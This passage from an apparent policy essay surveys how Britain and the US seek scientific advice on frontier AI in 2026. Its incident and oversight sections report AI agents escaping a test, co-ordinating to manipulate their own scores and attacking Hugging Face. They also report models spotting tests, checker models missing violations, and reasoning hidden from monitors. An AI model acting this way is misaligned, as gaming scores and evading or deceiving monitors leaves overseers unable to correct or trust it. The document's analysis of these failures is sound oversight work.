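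Funding does not guarantee access to the models, however. Several companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but no British law requires them to. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

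AISI still worked with OpenAI after the refusals, and by November it had tested the company's GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI needs permission to test, so companies can choose which models to submit, and the ones it sees may not be typical. It also has a reason to soften its criticism of any company whose next model it hopes to test. Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that willing companies share more than the law could easily make them share, and that the main developers are American and could keep a model out of Britain. Both replies have some force, but because companies can turn AISI away, it is in a much weaker position than America's reactor safeguards committee, which by law must review every new reactor.

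MPs in the same Commons debate also heard that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. His estimate was a personal judgement that nobody can check against experience, but it gave MPs a clearer idea of the size of the risk he had in mind than anything the Government Office for Science had published.

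### The move to the centre of government

Ministers have changed AISI's purpose and its place in government without needing anyone's consent. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious threats, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias. In July 2026, shortly after becoming prime minister, Burnham moved responsibility for it from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

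That office also houses a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says the Taskforce is meant to transform public services and promote growth. The Taskforce will direct the government's whole AI strategy and encourage the public sector to adopt AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, leads it. Patrick Vallance, who was GCSA during the pandemic, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister.

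The government says it modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, but the two are only partly comparable. The Vaccine Taskforce had one clear goal, and a separate regulator judged its vaccines. The AI Taskforce has many goals, and Britain has no regulator that must approve a frontier model before people can use it.

Putting AISI in the same office as a body that promotes AI recalls the conflicting duties of the Atomic Energy Commission and Britain's agriculture ministry. The conflict is less direct here, because AISI does not regulate anyone and the Taskforce does not sell AI, but officials who need companies to invest in Britain may still prefer that AISI not embarrass them. The arrangement also brings AISI much closer to the one person who can act on a warning, and AISI used that access four months later.

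The two bodies also share an adviser. Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, so she helped to produce the evidence and then advised on what to do about it. At the end of September she gave up both jobs for personal reasons and became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her job at the Taskforce is to raise security concerns, but she also holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The government did not name a new AI adviser to the prime minister at the time.

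### Matt Clifford's two roles

Few people understand frontier AI well, and many of them work for the companies that build it or might later. Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups, helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the government's 2025 plan for AI-led growth and advised the prime minister on AI. He also chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. In 2026 he took a senior job with Anthropic and planned to remain ARIA's chair.

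Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to Narayan on 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called Clifford's Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and said that combining it with the ARIA post "creates a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford keep both, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having ARIA's chair leave the room. She requested a reply by 18 September, which she intended to publish.

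The usual defence of such arrangements, that a rule against industry links would exclude most people who know the field, is weaker here than it was for Kate Bingham at the Vaccine Taskforce. Bingham took a temporary post in an emergency and the government needed her to start within days, whereas ARIA could have looked for another chair. A chair can leave the room for a decision about a single grant, but that does not work when a large share of the agency's research could affect the chair's employer. In Clifford's favour, ARIA's programme directors, not its chair, choose most of the projects, and his job there gave him no control over AISI, which tests Anthropic's models. But he had recently advised the prime minister on policy towards the industry he was joining, and the public could not know whether the prospect of such a job had affected his advice.

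In her letter, Onwurah also raised a July incident in which OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. AISI's directors discussed the incident at the end of November.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter dated Sunday 29 November. The letter appeared on the government's website the next afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026), and de Zoete and Burnikell announced it on AISI's site in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

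Their main conclusion was that AI might advance faster than people learn to oversee and control it. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that this could happen on the current course, and that the harm might be significant, but they did not estimate how likely it was.

The first part of their argument was that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, adds that for every day of their own work, each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work, up from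 half a day at the start of the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated from companies' internal data that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

If AI could eventually do all of this work, each model could build a better one without human help, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The directors said it was highly uncertain whether this would happen. The answer could greatly affect the pace of progress. Suppose a new generation of models now takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The following ones take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them arrive within two years, however many there are. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If that exactly cancels the extra help from AI, each generation still takes 12 months. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth.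 The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, says there are reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

The second part of the argument was that the methods for checking AI systems are getting weaker while the systems get stronger. The directors gave several kinds of evidence:

- *There is too much to read.* About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000.
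- *Models can tell when someone is testing them.* GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them.
- *Models are unreliable at checking other models.* When AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for safety violations in another model's work, it missed 19% of the known ones. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%.
- *Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning*, so there is less for a human or another model to inspect.

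The 85% figure makes a good test result much less reassuring. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of ordinary jobs but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 85% of runs, the testers will see it misbehave in only 1.5% of runs, about a seventh of the true rate. Real models are probably less consistent and may misbehave even when they suspect a test, but the testers cannot correct for this effect without knowing its size.

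The 50 records pose a similar problem. Even if they were a random sample and none was serious, up to 6% of the flagged records, or 6,000, could still be serious by the rule of three. Anthropic's staff presumably read the most worrying records first, which is a better use of their time, but they learn less about the rest that way.

Surprisingly, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse at checking other models when it had more information, possibly because the other model's explanation of its actions made a violation look innocent. Adding a second copy as a further check might not help much. Two checkers that each missed 19% of violations independently would both miss only about 4%, but the same explanation is likely to mislead two copies of the same model, much as one flood disabled most of the backup generators at Fukushima.

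The July incident gave the directors an example from outside AISI's tests. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, co-ordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. Nobody died, and one containment failure does not show how often others will occur. But it was a small accident of the kind advisers feared, and advisers on other new technologies have often had none to reason from.

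The directors were blunter about safety methods than about the future. They told Burnham that no known method can guarantee that a model will always behave as its developers want, Faisal reported. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These claims are much easier to check than the forecast about capabilities because they concern what people know now, and a company that disagreed could answer by producing such a method.

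A sceptic could also object that AISI has an interest in sounding the alarm, because it grows more important when people fear AI, much as weapons laboratories had an interest in finding new uses for warheads. That would matter more if the directors had asked Burnham to trust their judgement, but much of what they cited came from the companies, which have more to lose from strict rules than AISI has to gain. The sceptic could add, correctly, that the letter links faster research and weaker oversight without showing that they will lead to disaster. De Zoete and Burnikell warned that control might fall behind, but left open how likely serious harm was.

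### The prime minister's response

On Monday 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that he had received the letter the day before. He read two passages aloud, including the words "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). His office had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. The public had waited far longer to see the advice ministers were using in the BSE crisis and the early months of Covid-19.

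Some of the uncertainty was lost that day. After reading the first passage, Burnham added in his own words that AI without human developers had "come a lot closer in recent months", a phrase Reuters attributed to AISI. His office's press release said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", a firmer claim than the directors had made. In 1989 ministers had kept Southwood's reassurance about BSE and let his warning fade, whereas this time the caveat faded. Because AISI's text was public, anyone could compare it with what Burnham and his office had said.

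Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
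4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. He set out his position in a separate letter to the MPs the same day (Burnham 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

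None of the measures announced that day gave AISI a legal right to test a model. Burnham asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them independent evaluation. To show the difficulty with this, the MP Liam Byrne pointed out at the hearing that Anthropic had recently removed much of the evidence from an outside evaluator's report on how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the letter arrived, and said even they were worried about the lack of guardrails.

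An industry is more believable when it asks for rules than when it asks for none, because rules cost it money, but it may still want rules that suit it. Burnham's two sources of advice were also less independent of each other than they appeared, because the companies had supplied much of AISI's evidence, could refuse AISI access to their models and had spoken to the prime minister first.

Recent cyberattacks also helped the warning get attention. An attack that probably involved AI had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In these attacks people misused AI, which is a different danger from losing control of it, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other. Burnham discussed the two together, which was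 good politics, but if the attacks decline, ministers may wrongly conclude that the risk of losing control has declined too.

### Three international panels

A G20 agreement would be easier to reach if governments accepted the same evidence. Three international panels now review it.

The oldest of these bodies produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at Bletchley. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning. About 100 experts contribute, and AISI provides the secretariat. Some 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated representatives who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, member governments approve the summaries line by line. The report's writers do not have to agree with one another, and they make no policy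 recommendations.

The first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, openly described experts' disagreement about catastrophe. Some thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. They broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time were not capable of causing such a loss of control. Describing the disagreement avoids the weakness of SAGE's consensus minutes, but a minister can pick whichever group of experts they prefer, and the report did not give the number of experts in each.

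The report also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be unnecessary or useless, while those that wait for proof may act too late. Influenza advisers faced the same choice in 1976, and a trigger for action agreed in advance could help here too.

The second edition, published in February 2026, reported more direct evidence. Some models had learned to tell tests from real use. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report still concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but found that they were improving at relevant skills, such as working alone for long periods. It also said that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November, according to AISI's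 letter, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of its research tasks lasting several hours. An annual report on this subject goes out of date quickly, and Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States casting one of the two votes against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarise existing research in a form described in the founding resolution as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Their preliminary report was for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026.

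The UN panel has a much broader membership than the other two, so countries with no AI industry may trust it more. However, it does not run tests, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI, much as the organisers of Asilomar left weapons off their agenda. Bengio is also a member of the panel, which should help the two bodies avoid contradicting each other by accident but makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they shared no members.

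The European Union's scientific panel has a narrower scope than the others, but it is the only one with a formal way to start an investigation. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert" with their reasons and supporting facts. They can also send one if they think a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules but its developer has not said so.

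| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | AI Act, 2024 |
| Members | About 100 experts | 40 | Up to 60 |
| Who chooses them | The chair; governments nominate reviewers | General Assembly | European Commission |
| Main work | Annual review of evidence | Annual summary of research | Technical advice and alerts |
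| Formal power | None | None | Can alert the regulator |

After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer, test the model and, if necessary, restrict its sale, but it does not have to do any of this. Officials would still find a formal alert harder to overlook than the scattered warnings before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The panel's main difficulty will be finding out about a danger in time. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some never release them, so outside experts may not know about a model in time to send an alert. The Act lets the panel ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the experts must first explain why they need it.

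## American scientific advice on AI, 2023 to 2026

The EU's scientific panel can alert a regulator to a dangerous model, but most frontier AI companies are American, and the United States has no federal regulator for their models. It relies mainly on companies' voluntary promises, so the president needs advisers who can tell him whether those promises are enough.

### What PCAST told President Biden

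Members of PCAST, the president's outside science council, briefed Joe Biden on AI in September 2023 (McKenzie, 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). The next month Biden signed an executive order on AI, in which he asked the council how AI could help research on "major societal and global challenges". The order left national security, critical infrastructure and jobs to other reports, so the council had no instruction to study catastrophic risks.

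PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) describes how AI could speed up seven fields of science, from new materials to medicine. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led the work. The report's first recommendation is to expand a shared national computing resource for researchers. An earlier task force had expected the resource to cost about $500 million a year.

The summary lists AI's problems as wrong answers, bias, poor access to data, threats to privacy, heavy energy use and malicious users, but does not list loss of control. In its one paragraph on biological threats, the council recommended screening and monitoring to stop people from using AI to design toxins or more dangerous germs. It also wrote briefly that gain-of-function research would need closer supervision.

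The council argued that other countries would develop scientific uses of AI anyway, so "the greater risk would be not seizing the opportunity to lead the world". This is a fair argument for using AI to look for antibiotics, but a much weaker one for building ever more capable models, because companies and countries racing each other have less time to check whether the next model is safe.

The council also wrote that AI fully replacing people in real-world work was "still largely in the realm of the far future". Two and a half years later, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's research tasks that would take a person several hours. That is a long way from full replacement, but the council now seems to have overestimated how distant that prospect was.

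All 28 members approved the report in a one-hour public meeting held online. The minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), record one remark on biosecurity, from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who said that other government offices would work on new ways to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

In its farewell letter to Biden, *Future Opportunities for Science and Technology to Impact the Nation* (2025), PCAST said that its report had covered AI's risks as well as its promise. The letter's list of priorities for the future mentions AI as a way to speed up discovery and as a reason to build more power stations, but not as a source of danger. Biden bears much of the responsibility for this omission because the council answered the question he asked. But its members met him several times and could have suggested a second study.

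### A council from the technology industry

Donald Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 but appointed its first members only in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* names 13 members and says more will be appointed, up to a limit of 24. The co-chairs it names are Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

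| | Biden's council, April 2024 | Trump's first appointees, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| University professors and leaders, including former ones | 18 | 1 |
| Company executives and investors | 6 | 12 |
| Others | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 13 |

The total for Biden's council includes its three co-chairs, while the total for Trump's excludes Sacks and Kratsios. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, appears in both columns.

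Most of the new members would gain or lose money from rules on AI. Sergey Brin co-founded Google and Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and both companies build frontier models. Su and Nvidia's Jensen Huang run companies that sell the chips. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz come from Oracle, which rents out data centres, Michael Dell's company sells servers, and Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear and fusion companies that hope to sell power, which data centres badly need. The one academic, the Nobel prizewinning physicist John Martinis, also co-founded a quantum computing company.

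The obvious objection is that these people would be judging their own industry. If they found that some models were too dangerous to build without the government's permission, their companies could lose a great deal. None of the 13 comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, so some members also have a reason to be hard on these competitors.

American law offers some protection. Members of earlier councils served as special government employees, who are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. But officials can waive these rules for an adviser if they decide the government's need for that person outweighs the conflict. The dispute over Kennedy's vaccine committee suggests that a court might also enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance rule, but perhaps only after many months.

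The council's defenders can reply that much of the knowledge about frontier AI is inside companies. DeWitte, Mumgaard and Su are businesspeople, but they also have doctorates in science or engineering. And Trump is more likely to listen to people he chose and admires than to professors he distrusts. A council cannot warn a president who ignores or abolishes it, and Nixon abolished PSAC after its members opposed him in public.

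Industry influence is not new either. Five of the ten members of the working group behind Biden's AI report worked for Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Google and 3M. But their report then had to satisfy a council with a large academic majority.

The defence is strongest on computing and weakest on biology. The new council's 13 members include no doctor or infectious disease specialist. PCAST's 2009 swine flu group also had a member from the drug industry, but it included public health experts from outside the industry too. The new council could fill the gap by adding members or consulting outsiders.

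A calculation with invented numbers shows how much advisers' stake in the answer could matter. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being serious. Independent advisers would warn about it 80% of the time if it were serious and 5% of the time if it were not. Industry advisers, who are more reluctant to warn, would do so 30% and 1% of the time.

| | Independent advisers | Industry advisers |
|---|---|---|
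| Chance that the danger is serious if they warn of it | 64% | 77% |
| Chance that the danger is serious if they do not | 2% | 7% |

Reassurance from the industry hardly changes the original 10%, but a warning from it is more convincing than one from independent advisers. This is a reason to take executives' warnings seriously, unless the rules they want would mainly hurt their rivals.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its 120 days

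In September 2026, after AI agents escaped their makers' control, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He also told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people.

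On 4 October Trump named four leaders of a Super Intelligence Force to co-ordinate the government's AI policy. They include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and none of its leaders is a scientist. One of them, Scott Kupor, used to be a partner in Andreessen's investment firm, so he already had close ties to the council that would advise him.

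The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from PCAST, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover three areas:

- *Cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.* PCAST has some earlier work to build on here, because Biden's council had recommended ways to make power, water and similar systems more resilient.
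- *Biosecurity and dual-use applications.* This overlaps with the last assignment of the biosecurity board, the NSABB.
- *Model control and accountability.* The phrase is vague. It could mean whether people can keep control of advanced AI, or who is responsible when a company's model does something harmful.

The third area is the closest any president has come to asking PCAST about loss of control. The council could read it narrowly, as a question about legal responsibility, and answer without discussing the danger that worried the directors of Britain's AISI.

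The 120 days, counted from the day of the meeting, end on 12 February 2027. The council will need to report before then if the force is to use its findings. In early November the White House still described the report as something Trump had commissioned.

Biden's council spent almost six months on an easier subject. A short deadline does not always ruin a report. PCAST wrote its swine flu advice in about six weeks, though epidemiologists already had models of influenza. Rasmussen's team needed three years to estimate the risks of two types of reactor whose designs they could study in detail. In four months, PCAST could probably describe the main dangers and say where experts disagree, but it could not produce numerical risk estimates that deserve much confidence.

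The force will also get information from a system that Emil Michael, the defence under-secretary, is to build for companies to report break-ins, hacks and similar problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting.

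Small incidents like this are the best evidence available on rare failures. But collecting incident reports helps only if someone studies them and passes on the lessons, as the missed warnings before Three Mile Island showed. The council would write a better report if it could see the incident reports, though that might mean showing executives of Google and Meta how their competitors' systems had failed. An outside working group without ties to any AI company could read them for the council.

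The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires PCAST's reports to be public, and the president then has a year to give Congress his response. These requirements don't apply to the Super Intelligence Force, which consists of officials.

### The testing centre and its three names

Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart to AISI during the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The new AI Safety Institute was placed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release.

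In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In 2026 the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's choice of words.

CAISI's leaders changed quickly too. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the standards institute has been acting director since then, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on 8 November. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets and roughly twice what the reactor safeguards committee costs. But CAISI has to run its own tests, while the committee mostly reviews other people's calculations.

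CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. Its earlier reports contained specific findings that outsiders could check. In September 2025, for example, it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Leaving out details that could help hackers would be justified, but the centre could still publish a summary.

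The Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The account is credible but unconfirmed; the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that political staff might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Even without an order, staff who have seen one director fired within days may guess which results are unwelcome. Finding that a leading American model is dangerous would test the centre's independence much more severely than finding that a Chinese model is insecure, which suits any American administration. If the centre did not publish its findings, nobody outside the government could tell whether it had found an American model dangerous.

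Others argue that being closer to Trump could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the centre has had little of either inside the Commerce Department. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, though perhaps only because the company prefers one federal tester to different rules in every state.

AISI's move to the British prime minister's office did not stop its directors from giving a public warning in November. But AISI also publishes its test results regularly, so people would notice if it stopped. CAISI is moving closer to political power after it has already stopped publishing, which makes the critics' worry the more serious of the two until it resumes.

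### The National Academies

The National Academies are better protected from the White House because they are private bodies that choose their own members. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists their main recent work on AI, which covers research ethics, jobs, biotechnology and cybersecurity. None of the listed studies is about people losing control of AI. One likely reason is that the academies mostly study what a government agency or foundation pays them to study.

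Their March 2025 biotechnology report concluded that AI tools could help design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but could not design a new virus. Six months later, researchers in California announced that they had used an AI model called Evo to design complete, working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers started from a well-known natural one, so designing a human pathogen would be far harder. The committee had described the tools of the time fairly, but such advice can become outdated within months.

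The academies used a faster format, a "rapid expert consultation", to advise on cybersecurity in 2026. It found that AI would increase the risk of attacks in the near term but could strengthen defences in the long run if governments and companies invested and co-ordinated. This format suits AI better than a two-year study, although a small group working quickly has less time to find its own mistakes.

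### Congress without its own technology office

Congress once had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It cost about $20 million a year and wrote some 750 reports. Its staff usually set out several options and left the choice to Congress. This helped both parties use the work.

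In 1988 the office studied the software for President Reagan's planned missile defence. It warned of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. People who assess advanced AI have a similar problem when a model behaves differently in a test than in actual use.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995. They had reason to complain that its reports often took more than a year and could arrive after the vote they were meant to inform. Some members also thought the office had been biased against missile defence. Republicans expected Congress to get the same advice from the academies, universities and its other support agencies.

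Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office just by funding it. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the Senate did not agree. A review that Congress had requested recommended strengthening the existing agencies instead. Also in 2019, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), set up a team for science and technology.

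In April 2025 GAO published an assessment of generative AI, in which it listed unsafe systems and cyberattacks among the technology's risks. GAO said it was difficult to make definite statements about the risks, partly because developers do not disclose some important technical information. GAO can examine a federal agency such as CAISI, but it has no general power to make an AI company share its test results.

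Senators also went directly to the industry. In the autumn of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang attended the first, along with other company heads, trade unionists and civil rights leaders. The eighth was partly about "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development. They asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, but Congress has not passed such a requirement.

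It is hard to know whether the old office would have changed this. Congress heard many warnings about AI, and a trusted report does not ensure that a divided legislature will pass a law. The clearest loss is help in checking what companies and the White House tell Congress. The office's permanent staff could spend months on one technical question, answered to both parties, and did not depend on the president for their jobs.

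## Whether the earlier cases apply to AI, and designs drawn from them

People who want better scientific advice on AI often start from an older case, such as the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, the risk analysis of nuclear reactors, or the United Nations' climate panel. How well each case applies to AI depends on some practical features.

| | Recombinant DNA | Reactors | Climate | Advanced AI |
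|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people test the harm cheaply? | Yes, in mice and volunteers | Parts of the plant, but not a whole accident | No, but there are long records | Partly, but models may recognise a test |
| Who holds the evidence? | University scientists | Operators, who must show it to a regulator | Mostly public agencies and universities | Mostly companies |
| How fast does the subject change? | Over years | Over decades | Over decades | Over months |
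| Can the funder enforce rules? | Yes, for its own grantees | No, but a regulator can refuse a licence | No | Rarely, because companies pay for the work |
| Are there experts outside the industry? | Many | Some | Most of them | Some, but companies hire many of them |

### Asilomar

The most detailed comparison is *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that had long warned about AI. It lists six features that make work on AI safety look unpromising. The danger is new, the prediction is complicated, and few leading scientists are worried. The remedies may be useless if the danger isn't real, there is little chance to learn from mistakes, and people have to act fifteen years or more in advance.

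Grace found that the biologists of 1975, like AI researchers, faced a fairly new and complicated danger and could not safely learn from mistakes. But eminent scientists led the biologists' effort, whereas in 2015 AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, and David Baltimore recalled that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Both differences have since shrunk, because prominent computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio now give the warnings and AI agents have already escaped from a test.

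It is less clear that Asilomar's rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines germs escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the germs cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the problem, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay the disaster by about a month. Similarly, a rule that halves the number of AI break-ins would be very useful against ordinary hacking but would do little about a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

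Grace also doubts that the scientists would have stopped permanently if the experiments had looked moderately dangerous, because many of them wanted to continue their work and avoid regulation. They had agreed to a pause they expected to end. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises the study, says the meeting plausibly averted regulation but leaves open whether that was good for society.

The rules held partly because NIH made them a condition of its grants. No funder has that power over the leading AI companies. The nearest equivalent is an industry scheme such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let more than 50 organisations test its Mythos model before public release. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* calls it the most robust attempt so far at self-governance for frontier models, but concedes that it excludes some other developers and cannot block a release.

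Benjamin Hurlbut makes a broader objection in *Taking responsibility* (2025). He accepts that letting scientists govern themselves can win public acquiescence for a while, but argues that it has eventually led to distrust. This is hard to prove because distrust of science has many other causes, though the quarrels over pathogen research are consistent with it.

The 2025 anniversary meeting also suggests that the outcome of the 1975 meeting would be hard to repeat. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the field was tiny in 1975 and that its tools are now cheap and widespread. A participant from NC State University wrote that no consensus emerged. The meeting produced 27 "entreaties" instead of one statement, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Frontier AI is more like the biology of 1975 in that only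 a few companies can build the strongest models, but those companies have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

### Reactor risk analysis

Several researchers want AI developers to borrow the safety case from nuclear engineering. A safety case is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of Rasmussen's method that combines the results in a "risk report card".

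*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, identifies the main difficulty: the classical method assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system could fail before it does. Engineers can do this for a pump because they know what it is for and how pumps break, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, which can do things its developers never planned.

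Assuming that safeguards fail independently is an even bigger problem for AI than it was for reactors. Suppose a company relies on an automatic monitor, a second model and a human reviewer to catch a model's harmful actions, and each misses 1 in 100. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model being checked has learned to disguise its actions from all of them, the chance that all three miss is about 1 in 1,000. Rasmussen's team never had to estimate the chance of deception, because reactor parts cannot deceive inspectors.

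A reactor also stays much the same for forty years, which leaves time to correct the analysis, while a safety case for an AI model may be obsolete within months. A reactor's operator must show its evidence to a regulator that can refuse a licence. Without such a regulator, an AI company would write its own safety case, judge it and decide what to publish.

These objections apply mainly to using the method to produce one overall probability. The Lewis group reached a similar view of Rasmussen's work in 1978, when it recommended event trees for finding weak points. An AI developer that drew an event tree would at least have to state which safeguards it relied on and why it expected them to fail independently.

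### A climate panel for AI

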